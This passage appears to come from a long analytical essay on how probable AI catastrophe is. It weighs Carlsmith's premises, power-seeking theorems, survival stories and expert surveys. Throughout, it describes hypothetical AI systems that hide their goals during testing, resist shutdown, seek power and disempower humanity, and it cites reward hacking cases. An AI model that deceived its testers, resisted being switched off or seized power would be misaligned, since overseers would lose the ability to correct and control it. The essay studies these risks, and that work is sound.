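Even at the lowest floor, the claim is far from trivial. Everything carries some risk of harm, but very few things have a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everybody, and people would certainly want to know about a new one. The claim is also close to obvious at that floor, because a critic who denied it would have to be 99.9% sure that a kind of machine nobody has built would not kill everybody. The claim is nearly as secure at a floor of 1%.

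At a threshold of 5%, denying the claim is no longer absurd. People are often 95% sure that a new technology won't cause a catastrophe, and they are usually right, but they need a better reason than "it will probably be fine." At 10%, the comparisons with aliens and geniuses give less support for the claim, since a person could be worried by both and still put the risk at 7%. At 50%, the claim is an intermediate reading and needs its own argument.

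A serious risk can still be worth taking. Dynomight's reader gave the example of breeder reactors, which make it easier for countries to build nuclear weapons but could also supply enough energy to slow global warming. Dynomight accepted that anyone recommending a policy has to weigh the risks against the rewards.

### Applying the tests

With the floor at 5%, how does the modest reading compare with Moore's belief that he had hands?

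A Moorean datum should be better supported than the other side's premises taken together. The best case against the modest reading is that several safeguards stand between a superintelligence and a catastrophe. The system may turn out to want nothing harmful. If it does want something harmful, its makers may catch the problem in testing, and if they miss it, people may still manage to switch the system off. Suppose that each safeguard has a one-in-three chance of failing and that the failures are independent. The risk is then

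> 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 ≈ 3.7%

which is below the floor. Moore's method works best against an argument that needs all its premises, because one doubtful premise is enough to sink it. The case from safeguards is harder to dismiss, since only one of them has to work, and a critic can reject the modest reading without being very sure of any of them.

It is hard to see why the failures would be independent when the same ability could cause all of them. A system clever enough to hide its goals during testing is probably clever enough to stop people from switching it off. Suppose the chance that the system has harmful goals is 1/3, that testing fails to catch them half the time, and that the off switch fails in half of those cases. The risk is then 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 8.3%. This favors the modest reading, but 8.3% is not far above the 5% floor, and different guesses would put the risk below it.

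The evidence must also justify people's confidence. The modest reading meets this standard more easily because it can be justified without evidence that catastrophe is likely, as long as there is no good evidence that catastrophe is very unlikely.

People with no theory to defend should agree on a Moorean datum and be able to state it without technical concepts. The modest reading does quite well on being statable without technical concepts. *AI Doomerism in 1879*, a LessWrong post, reprints a chapter by the novelist George Eliot, who wrote before machine learning existed. Her narrator imagines machines that learn to repair and reproduce themselves and so "drive men altogether out of the field." The modest reading does less well on agreement, since the narrator's friend Trost thinks the whole idea is absurd, and people like Trost are still common.

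A person could give up the modest reading and change few of their other beliefs. They could remain as wary as ever of strangers, snakes and unmarked bottles, and make an exception for AI on the grounds that people build it. By contrast, someone who stopped believing they had hands would also have to stop believing in nearly everything they had ever seen or touched.

There are also credible ways to debunk the belief, at least as some people hold it. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the prospect of AI destroying humanity a story that the AI industry has imposed. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) has a strong reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when he had no job in technology. Researchers with no company to promote are just as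 worried. More plausibly, a critic in the discussion of Eliot's chapter suspects that many arguments for doom come down to a gut reaction against mechanical minds. Decades of films about killer robots have probably strengthened that reaction. But disbelief in the danger can be debunked too. Gowers admits that he avoided the subject partly because he feared it would give him moral responsibilities he didn't want, much as he had once avoided reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* in case it made him a vegetarian.

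Moore's method protects a belief from purely philosophical challenges, but many possible objections to the modest reading are empirical. If developers found a way to confine very capable agents that kept working as the agents improved, the estimate of the risk should fall, however obvious the danger had seemed.

Finally, a Moorean datum should survive arguments that nobody has thought of yet. The modest reading is better protected against these than it looks, because it covers only agents "with goals we are unsure of". If somebody invented a reliable way to read an AI system's goals, the modest reading would stop applying to that system. To refute the reading, somebody would have to show that smarter-than-human agents are safe even when their goals are unknown. That may be possible, so the protection is incomplete.

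### People make AI, and nobody made the aliens

*X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion (2025)*, a blog post, rejects the comparison with aliens because humans will have chances to shape AI that they would never get with an alien civilisation. This is a good objection to the third step of Dynomight's argument. Developers choose what a system learns from, test it before release and retrain it when they dislike the results, so they know more about it than they would about a spaceship full of aliens.

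How much this helps depends on how well the shaping works. Amodei describes training as closer to "growing" something than building it, and warns that testing could miss a problem because models behave differently in different circumstances. Farmers have bred cattle for thousands of years, and bulls still kill people. The objection should lower anyone's estimate of the risk, but it brings the estimate below 5% only if the shaping is very reliable.

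Some of the differences make AI more worrying than the aliens. There are only 30 aliens, with no more on the way, whereas Amodei expects that a company will be able to run millions of copies of a powerful system, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A reader suggested adding something like this to the alien story, but Dynomight declined because it would give people who doubted that AI could multiply so quickly a reason to reject the comparison.

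Another reader in the frontpage thread pointed out that people can easily terminate a computer program. The reply was that OpenAI couldn't even get rid of GPT-4o, an old chatbot model. OpenAI had withdrawn it that August and brought it back when users complained, so the obstacle was the customers, not the model. The example is still a fair warning that people who can shut a system down may not want to. A system that runs the electricity grid would be much harder to give up than a favourite chatbot.

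### Is "more capable" a clear idea?

An IQ of 300 has no literal meaning. IQ tests compare people with other people, and on the usual scale 300 would be more than thirteen standard deviations above the average, which no test could measure. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) objects more broadly that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to superintelligence. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it has to learn about the world by observing and experimenting, as people do.

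In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument requires nothing more. Psychologists have found that different mental abilities tend to go together in humans, in rats and across primate species. AI models that are better at translating are likewise better at writing sonnets. Pinker has doubted further progress since 2019. When he and Alexander argued about it in 2022, language models struggled to add one trophy to two. An internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

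The reply shows that "more capable" makes sense, but not that capability brings power. Mike Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that people who compare our future with that of gorillas never explain which abilities would put us at a machine's mercy, or how the machine would use them to gain power over people who resist. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, but a weaker one of the modest reading, which is about agents more capable than humans in general. Such an agent would be better than us at persuading people, making money and breaking into computers, and humans have gained a good deal of power in those ways.

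### Do the systems have to want anything?

The modest reading is about agents with goals, and several critics doubt that AI will have any. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry answers "nothing much". *Computers Don't Want (2025)*, a Computational Complexity blog review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, grants that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. Gowers made much the same objection to Yudkowsky in January 2025, in a three-hour recorded conversation that was never released. He now thinks his argument was the sort that makes people who know the subject roll their eyes.

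Much of the disagreement is about the word "want". Stockfish has a goal in the sense that matters here, though it doesn't want anything the way a hungry person wants lunch. If the critics mean that AI will have no feelings or desires, they may be right, but the danger doesn't depend on whether it has them.

If they mean that AI systems won't steer reliably towards anything, they are disputing whether anyone will build the agents that the modest reading describes, which matters a great deal in practice. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, begins her outline of the case for worrying with goal-directedness, and gives three reasons to expect it before she looks for flaws in the argument. Goal-directed systems are useful, so companies will pay for them. Training may produce them even when nobody intends it. And a system with somewhat inconsistent goals may tend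 to become more consistent over time. The commercial reason is the easiest to check, since companies already sell systems that work through long tasks on their own.

*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* avoids the question of goals. Its premises are that AI will probably change every aspect of life very quickly, and that rapid change is hard to steer, especially when powerful groups disagree about where to go. It concludes that the result could be terrible for humans. Someone convinced that computers want nothing can accept every step. But it concludes only that a bad outcome is possible, and it is not really about agents, so it supports a claim close to the modest reading rather than the modest reading itself.

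### Nobody has ever seen one

Moore could look at his hands, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. If common-sense beliefs must be about things people have noticed, as Lycan holds, the modest reading can't be one.

A defender can reply that the modest reading is a claim about our present evidence, which we can examine now. A lack of observations also weakens the critic's case more, because only the critic needs to be nearly certain. Gowers, for example, doesn't know how worried he ought to be, so he has not ruled out 5%.

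But the argument needs more than ignorance. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. Physicists could be almost certain that it was safe, even if a layperson might have thought nobody could be sure, because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth with even more energy for billions of years without destroying it. If anyone had comparable evidence that superintelligence was safe, the modest reading would be false, however alarming the aliens sounded. So far nobody does. The optimists' best evidence is that people have usually made new machines safer with practice, but those machines were not cleverer than the people fixing them.

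### What researchers and the public believe

Recent surveys show that worry about AI is very common. The figures for researchers in the first two rows come from Alexander. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports the newest survey. The public's answers appear in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
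|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences | Chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Over half gave at least 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | The same | Whether AI safety research should have higher priority | 72% said yes |
| Reported in November 2026 | AI researchers | Whether to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI | Over half in favour |
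| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | 1,770 American adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% said somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | The same | How likely AI is to become too advanced for humans to control | 63% said somewhat or very likely |

The AI Impacts survey is the most useful because it asked for a probability. Anyone who gave at least 10% also accepts a floor of 5%, so a majority of the researchers accept the modest reading, probably including some who answered below 10%. As with Carlsmith's estimate, the answers also include the chance that nobody builds superintelligence. If a researcher who answered 10% thinks there is an even chance that somebody will build it, and expects a catastrophe only in that case, their probability of catastrophe if it is built is 20%.

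Experts agree much less beyond that point. Up to half of the researchers gave less than 10%. Among the well-known experts Alexander lists, Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI to found an alignment nonprofit, once gave even odds of doom soon after AI reaches human level, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says about 80%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning, isn't worried. Experts can therefore agree that the risk is serious and still disagree about nearly everything else. Vague wording can hide this disagreement. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, a phrase that many people with much lower estimates could also use.

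The two remaining surveys are harder to interpret. Someone might want to slow AI development because they fear extinction or because they fear job losses. The public's answers about whether AI will destroy humanity are, if anything, too strong to test for the modest reading. A person who thinks this outcome is likely believes far more than the modest reading requires, while someone who answered "not very likely" could still put the chance at 10% and accept the modest reading.

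### Why wide agreement is not enough

Widespread agreement can be wrong, and its strength as evidence depends on how people came to agree. Most people who worry about superintelligence have met the same few books, films and comparisons, so a thousand worried researchers haven't reached their views independently. They are still better placed than most of us to notice if the danger were imaginary, so the fact that so many of them remain worried is some evidence that it is real.

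People may also be agreeing to different things. Pinker grants in the subtitle of his open letter that the dangers of AI are real, and his follow-up, *Will We All Go Together When We Go? (2026)*, separates AI safety from AI doom. Someone could accept the letter's subtitle while thinking only of fraud and cyberattacks.

People act all day on the belief that they have hands, which supports it in a way no survey can measure. Most of the Americans who told YouGov that AI would probably destroy humanity presumably went back to work afterwards, and in the same survey 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles asks what a belief like that is really doing. Eliot's narrator had a similar doubt about his own vision of the machines, and admitted of its premises that "Nobody really holds them." This doubt may be unfair to the public, since one person can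 do very little about AI and people also go to work under the threat of nuclear war, but it doesn't arise at all for Moore's belief in his hands.

LeCun's dissent matters for a similar reason. Someone who sincerely denied having hands would seem unwell, but LeCun seems to be a distinguished computer scientist who disagrees with Hinton, and we would have to look at his reasons to find out whether he is wrong.

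So the modest reading is not a Moorean fact in Lewis's sense, one we can hold against any philosophical argument before hearing it, though with a floor of 1% it comes fairly close. At 5% it is still well enough supported that someone who hears a proof that superintelligence must be safe, say because computers can't want things, can reasonably suspect a mistake before finding one. They can't presume the same about evidence of how AI systems behave, and their confidence in the 5% claim doesn't justify the same confidence in a 50% claim.

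## What has to be added to the modest reading to reach the strong one?

Someone who accepts a 5% chance of catastrophe and wants to argue for 95% needs further claims about what the agents will want, how far they will go to get it and whether anyone will be able to stop them. A bridging premise is a claim of this kind, added to the modest reading to reach the strong one. In 2021 Carlsmith wrote out a full argument for catastrophe and put a probability on every step, which makes it much easier to see what the bridging premises would have to establish.

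### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report has two parts, and the first, his backdrop remark about playing with fire, is close to the modest reading. He is careful not to overstate it. He questions the common argument that chimpanzees are at our mercy because we are cleverer than they are, pointing out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, yet mice have never been at their mercy. He still worries that a misaligned agent would work against efforts to clean up the damage, unlike nuclear contamination, which spreads without any aim.

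The second part argues for the risk of one specific catastrophe. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what power over people would let them do. The premises all concern what happens by 2070, and each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

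| Premise | Probability, April 2021 | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
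| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

That is where the well-known 5% estimate came from, but it is now out of date. Carlsmith raised his total to over 10% in May 2022 without giving new figures for the separate premises. Even in 2021, he warned readers not to rely too heavily on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

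### How high the numbers would have to be

For the probabilities of six premises to multiply to more than 95%, they would have to average about 99.15% each, and none could be below 95%. Carlsmith gave his highest probability, exactly 95%, to the last premise, so the product would reach 95% only if the other five were certain.

This is a harder test than the strong reading has to pass, because the strong reading doesn't predict a catastrophe by 2070. It supposes that somebody builds the agents before alignment is solved, which roughly grants the first three premises. It also stops at loss of control, so it can do without the sixth. That leaves the fourth and fifth, and on the 2021 numbers they give

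> 0.65 × 0.40 = 26%

These two premises would each need a probability of about 97.5% to reach 95% together. They only loosely match the strong reading, since alignment could be much harder than misalignment and still be solved by somebody willing to commit the resources. Even so, they show that in 2021 Carlsmith was well above the modest reading's 5% floor and far below the strong reading's 95%.

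Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimated the probabilities in a three-premise version of the same argument in his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He gave 85% for the systems arriving by 2070, 95% for alignment being the much harder path, and 95% for the misaligned systems then causing an existential catastrophe, for a product of 77%. The third figure is the relevant one for the strong reading, and Carlsmith had put it at 20%. When Soares estimated all six premises off the cuff, he gave the last three 95%, 95% and 100%, or about 90% together. So even Soares was at the 95% line once and slightly below it once, though he suspected that all his figures were too low.

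The two men therefore disagree mostly about whether a misaligned system, once deployed, would seek power on a catastrophic scale, and whether it would succeed.

### From useful power to catastrophic power

Instrumental convergence is the usual explanation for why an agent with a goal nobody intended would want power over people. It is the idea that a few intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. A robot that has been switched off can't fetch coffee or make paperclips, so robots with quite different jobs all have a reason to stay on. Money, information and computing power are similarly useful for many different goals.

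Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this answer runs together claims of very different strength. With his wording simplified, they are:

Goal Realization is the claim that some things, such as power, would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

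An agent can find something useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue money to some extent, but few would rob a bank for it. Hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, and Thorstad thinks most people would find ruling the world unappealing even if they could do it.

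The example shows that the steps are separate, which is what Thorstad needs. It is less useful as a forecast, because an agent with his scruples is already fairly well aligned, and the strong reading is about agents whose makers don't know how to give them scruples. Makers without a reliable method might still succeed by luck or get most of the way there, so the strong reading needs the bridging premise that they will almost never do either.

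Defenders usually support that premise by pointing to misalignment, and Thorstad objects that the word covers too much. Even a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. To threaten everyone, a system would have to be badly misaligned, either because it gave far too little weight to human disempowerment or because it valued something else enough to outweigh that harm.

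Two common stories describe how that could happen. In one, developers reward the wrong thing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everybody tumours to speed up the trials. In a real experiment, an agent earned reward by reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. In the other story, a goal that worked in training produces the wrong behaviour in a new setting. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

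Thorstad accepts that such errors happen and that some will escape detection. He doubts that they will grow to the required size, because the worst examples involve very simple systems with no understanding of what people meant. He put Russell's case to GPT-4o, which refused to give anybody tumours and explained why. This is good evidence that the model understood the request, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do, since a system that wanted to disempower people would presumably give the same answer. Thorstad himself says that such a system would hardly announce its plans. The disagreement is about whether systems that understand human values well will also come to act on them.

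### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with a mathematical one. In the best-known attempt, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues study an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each.

In a simplified case, the agent must settle permanently in one of ten states, one of which is being shut down, and each state has a different reward. If the rewards are shuffled in every possible way, shutdown gets the best reward in only a tenth of the shuffles, so in the other nine-tenths the agent does better by avoiding it. The theorem generalises this. When one choice leaves an agent all the options that another does and more, up to relabelling, at least as many shuffles favour the first choice as the second. Shutdown leaves the agent almost no options, so the shuffles usually favour avoiding it.

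Thorstad has three complaints about using this to support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. First, avoiding shutdown is the wrong step in the argument to focus on. It matters once an agent is already trying to disempower people and they try to turn it off, but it doesn't explain why the agent started. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that agents will also gather resources at everyone else's expense. But "power" in their theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and an agent could have more of it because it wanted to save the whales.

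His next objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. In the simplified case, if there are 990 dream states and nine others, one of the dream states gets the best reward in more than 99% of the shuffles. By the reasoning that made shutdown look unattractive, most agents should now choose Dreamland. Either they would, and the problem has an easy solution, or a clever agent would refuse because it can see that Dreamland is just shutdown split into more states, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict what clever agents do.

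The last complaint is the most serious. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would rob her. It doesn't follow that he is honest by luck, or that he becomes more dangerous as blackmail and murder are added to his options, even though each addition increases the share of shuffles that favour a crime. Some process produced his values, and some process will produce an AI system's. The theorem describes agents whose goals are in effect drawn at random, and no theorem about shuffling can establish how closely training resembles a random draw.

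### The temptation of near-absolute power

The best reply comes from another philosopher, Tarsney (2025), who thinks the defenders have a real insight that their existing theorems don't capture. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he drops most of Turner's assumptions. He assumes only that the agent maximises expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) and that we know nothing about which outcomes it prefers. He defines an agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. On several precise versions of this definition, an agent with randomly chosen preferences is more likely than not to choose more power over less.

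But Tarsney also proves that many pairs of options can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An easily pleased agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, expects a value of 1 from A and 5/6 from B. A fussy agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, expects 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B. So we can't say which option an agent is more likely to take without knowing whether it is fussy.

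This difficulty mostly disappears when the prize is big enough. No expected-utility maximiser would prefer another position to one in which it could bring about any outcome it liked with certainty, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. This is a good answer to the bank robbery example, because a robber gets only some money and a fair chance of prison. Even a dictator has to worry about rivals and gives up a quiet life. A superintelligence that could simply win would face a much more tempting choice than any human has had.

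Tarsney acknowledges that an agent is less tempted to seize power if it can already expect very good results without doing so, or if trying would have serious downsides. His result also predicts little in a world of many competing AI systems, where none could hope for anything like absolute power. And gaining power does not always mean taking it from someone else. If everyone in a group of friends will accept any pizza topping another suggests, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Humans who might switch an AI off are less accommodating, so this last point supports optimism only a little.

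The larger gap is the assumption that we know nothing about an agent's preferences. An agent might have a built-in dislike of seizing power, and Tarsney replies that, under this assumption, a built-in liking is just as probable. That is true, but we do know that developers will be trying to create the dislike. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. He also remarks that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligence seeking power "would be more than enough to worry about". It would be, but someone who worries for that reason holds an intermediate reading at most.

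### Hidden assumptions

Amodei thinks that pessimists have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. As he describes the argument, developers train AI systems on a huge variety of tasks, such as writing apps and designing drugs, and gaining power helps with most of them. The system therefore learns a general habit of gaining power, treats the real world as one more task, and takes over. He objects that this assumes, without saying so, that the system single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. In his company's experience, models pick up a range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and later training mostly selects among these. He adds that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often a neat story about training turns out to be wrong.

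The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls this a straw man. He quotes Yudkowsky, who says that writers use the example of an AI that wants only paperclips because one goal is easier to explain, and that an AI with a hundred goals would behave exactly the same way. Zvi adds that power is useful for any set of goals that doesn't directly rule it out, so an agent that cared about virtue or duty would also see a reason to seek it. As for the humanlike characters, he expects a sufficiently advanced system to "get over it" and act optimally.

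Yudkowsky is right that having more goals doesn't in itself make an AI safer, since one that wanted staples as well as paperclips would be no less dangerous. But it matters a great deal what the goals are. If one of the hundred is that people should run their own lives, and it carries enough weight, the agent has a reason to leave them in charge, just as Thorstad has a reason to stay out of the bank vault. The claim that power is useful for nearly any goal is only Goal Realization, which Thorstad doesn't dispute. So Yudkowsky's reply removes the need for the assumption that Amodei named, but it still depends on a more important one, that none of the system's goals protects us.

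It is also unclear why a system would outgrow its values as it became smarter. Lists of convergent goals usually include preserving one's final goals, because an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. If a model's humanlike character included real concern for people, the pessimists' own argument suggests that it would try to keep that concern, and that it would try just as hard to keep any bad values it had.

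Amodei accepts one version of the pessimistic argument. AI systems develop odd behaviour for many reasons, some of it will be persistent and coherent, and some of that will be destructive. A system might conclude that it is inside a video game in which the aim is to eliminate the other players, or that humans deserve extermination for eating animals. The argument doesn't depend on predicting which of these will happen. Zvi rightly calls this an "extremely modest and obvious claim", and it is more or less the modest reading.

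Zvi gets further by considering many systems instead of one. Even if any given system might turn out fine, he considers it inevitable by default that some will go wrong. Arithmetic partly supports him. If a thousand systems each have an independent 0.3% chance of turning dangerous, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. But for humans to lose control, that system would also have to beat everyone else, including the other 999 systems if they are on our side.

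### Wanting power and getting it

In 2021 Carlsmith estimated only a 40% chance that AI causing a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower everyone. That much damage, about six times Hurricane Katrina's, would be terrible but far short of ending human control. A rogue system would need computers, money and probably human helpers, and it would have to hide from people using other AI systems to search for it. Large accidents would also provoke a response, as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power.

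Soares thinks that overpowering humanity mainly takes intelligence, which a smarter-than-human AI would have. It could design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's blood and then kill everyone at once, and it could hire people over the internet to make the first parts. He also expects the danger to arrive suddenly, because a machine design that is 90% right wouldn't kill 90% as many people. So there may be only a narrow range of ability in which a system can do a trillion dollars of damage but can't kill everyone, and people may never get the frightening but survivable accident that Carlsmith is counting on.

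Even if an AI accident did give governments a warning, Soares predicted that they would waste it. He pointed out that even after Covid, they had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, although its benefits are doubtful and only a handful of academics defend it. AI would be harder to ban because it has enormous profits and whole industries behind it. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but thought that if a rogue AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people, countries would ban the research and threaten to bomb anyone who continued it. Soares agreed that such an accident might be enough, but doubted that we would be lucky enough to get that warning.

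The case doesn't depend on the microscopic machines, which are speculative. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that an AI could pull ahead of humans through any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. The argument is disjunctive, meaning that any one of these advantages would be enough, so refuting one leaves the others open.

The two men also disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. Carlsmith's systems need only beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power, whereas MIRI defines superintelligence as surpassing humans at everything, including war. Far fewer things could stop a system like that, so the 26% from his fourth and fifth premises is probably too low for superintelligence. Raising it to 95% would require believing that human defences, backed by whatever weaker AI systems people can trust, would almost always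 fail.

### When survival needs many things to go right

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) He thinks survival is the unlikely outcome because it requires three things, and failure at any one of them is enough for ruin. Somebody has to find a way of using AGI that keeps anyone else's AGI from destroying the world, they have to solve the technical problem of alignment, and their organisation has to be run well enough to use the result safely.

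In his comments on the six premises, Soares shows how the arithmetic changes when one argues in this direction. Suppose that humanity survives only with at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and competently. Somebody trying to be reasonably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%. The chance of survival is then

> 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 22.5%

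which leaves a 77.5% chance of catastrophe, although each requirement was at least as likely as not. (Soares says that these aren't his own numbers.)

Carlsmith answered, in the same exchange, that humanity might survive even if not all three requirements were met. Perhaps fifteen years would be enough, or perhaps the problem is easy enough for a fairly careless field to solve. If there is a 30% chance of surviving when at least one requirement fails, the total chance of survival rises from 22.5% to about 46% (0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30). So a list of requirements supports the strong reading only if each one is really necessary.

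Soares also knows that his requirements are connected. He thinks the link is how competently people handle AI, and he expects them to handle it about as badly as they handled Covid. He accepts that adding more obstacles to the list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about this. His confidence depends much less on the length of the list than on his low opinion of human institutions. Readers can assess that bridging premise without knowing anything about machine learning.

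### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four main ways humanity could still be around in a few thousand years. In a technical plateau, nobody works out how to build extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans it. In the alignment story, the systems exist but their goals keep them from destroying us. In the oversight story, some systems have goals that would lead them to destroy us, but we reliably catch them and switch them off.

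Any one of these stories is enough for humanity to survive, so humanity perishes only if all four fail. The table shows the chance that five imaginary people, described by Cappelen and colleagues, give each story of coming true if the earlier ones have failed. The last column, added here, leaves out the two plateaus because the strong reading assumes that somebody builds the systems.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction | Chance if somebody builds the systems |
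|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 81% |

Nobody in the table reaches 95%. Even the pessimist's estimate would rise only to 90% if they learned that the alignment story had also failed. The comparison is slightly unfair to the strong reading, because "destruction" here leaves out one way of losing control, a future in which AI systems govern and people are otherwise left in peace. It covers extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to run their own lives.

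Cappelen and colleagues use the table to defend something like the modest reading. Even someone who is 80% sure of a plateau has to be at least 75% sure of alignment or oversight to keep the risk at 5% or below. They chose to list survival stories partly because this puts the burden of proof on the sceptics, who have to explain how humanity survives instead of criticising someone else's account of how it doesn't. It is fair to ask optimists to explain their reasoning, but shifting the burden of proof doesn't change any of the probabilities.

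The argument about oversight comes closest to supplying a premise that links the modest reading to the strong one. Every safeguard depends on something that can fail, such as a human supervisor or an off switch. Small risks build up over time, and every so often AI systems will gain an ability that the existing safeguards weren't designed for. A constant risk of one in a thousand per year comes to about 10% over a century and about 95% over 3,000 years. A person could reach the strong reading this way without thinking any particular year was very dangerous.

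The risk has to stay constant, though. If it started at one in a thousand and fell by 1% of its value every year, the total risk would never reach 10%. Cappelen and colleagues consider the hope that AI will help make AI safer. They answer that safety would sometimes be ahead of danger and sometimes behind it, with enough bad periods to destroy humanity eventually. That may be right, but it is a prediction about thousands of years of technology, and it is hard to see how anyone could be 95% sure of it.

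### How the choice of list drives the estimate

Someone who knows nothing about AI might give every item on every list a 50% chance. Their estimate of the risk would then depend entirely on which kind of list they read.

| Items on the list | Chance of catastrophe, if it needs every item | Chance of catastrophe, if survival needs every item |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 93.75% |
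| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Someone who knows nothing about the five items can still arrive at a probability below the floor of the modest reading or above the threshold of the strong one. Soares suspected that something like this had happened to Carlsmith. Giving each premise a 50% chance would yield 1.6% for Carlsmith's six-premise version and 12.5% for his three-premise version, and his estimate of 5% lies between the two.

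The calculation depends on whether an outcome requires every item on a list or just one. Destruction requires all of Carlsmith's premises to hold, and it also requires all four survival stories to fail, so the probabilities combine in the same way. Carlsmith tried rewriting his own argument as a list of reasons we might be fine, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares pointed out that this was not an independent check, because any one of the reasons was enough for survival, which made it the original calculation in inverted form.

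The same choice affects how large a disagreement looks. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The strong optimist's chance of survival is less than three times the pessimist's. (Cappelen and colleagues attach the larger figure to survival, which is a slip.)

Soares recommends listing everything that catastrophe requires and everything that survival requires, then trying to reconcile the two lists. This is good advice, but Carlsmith was also right to reply that some predictions require many things to happen. For example, to estimate the chance that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack, you should multiply the probabilities of each step. Whether AI catastrophe also requires many things to happen is an empirical question.

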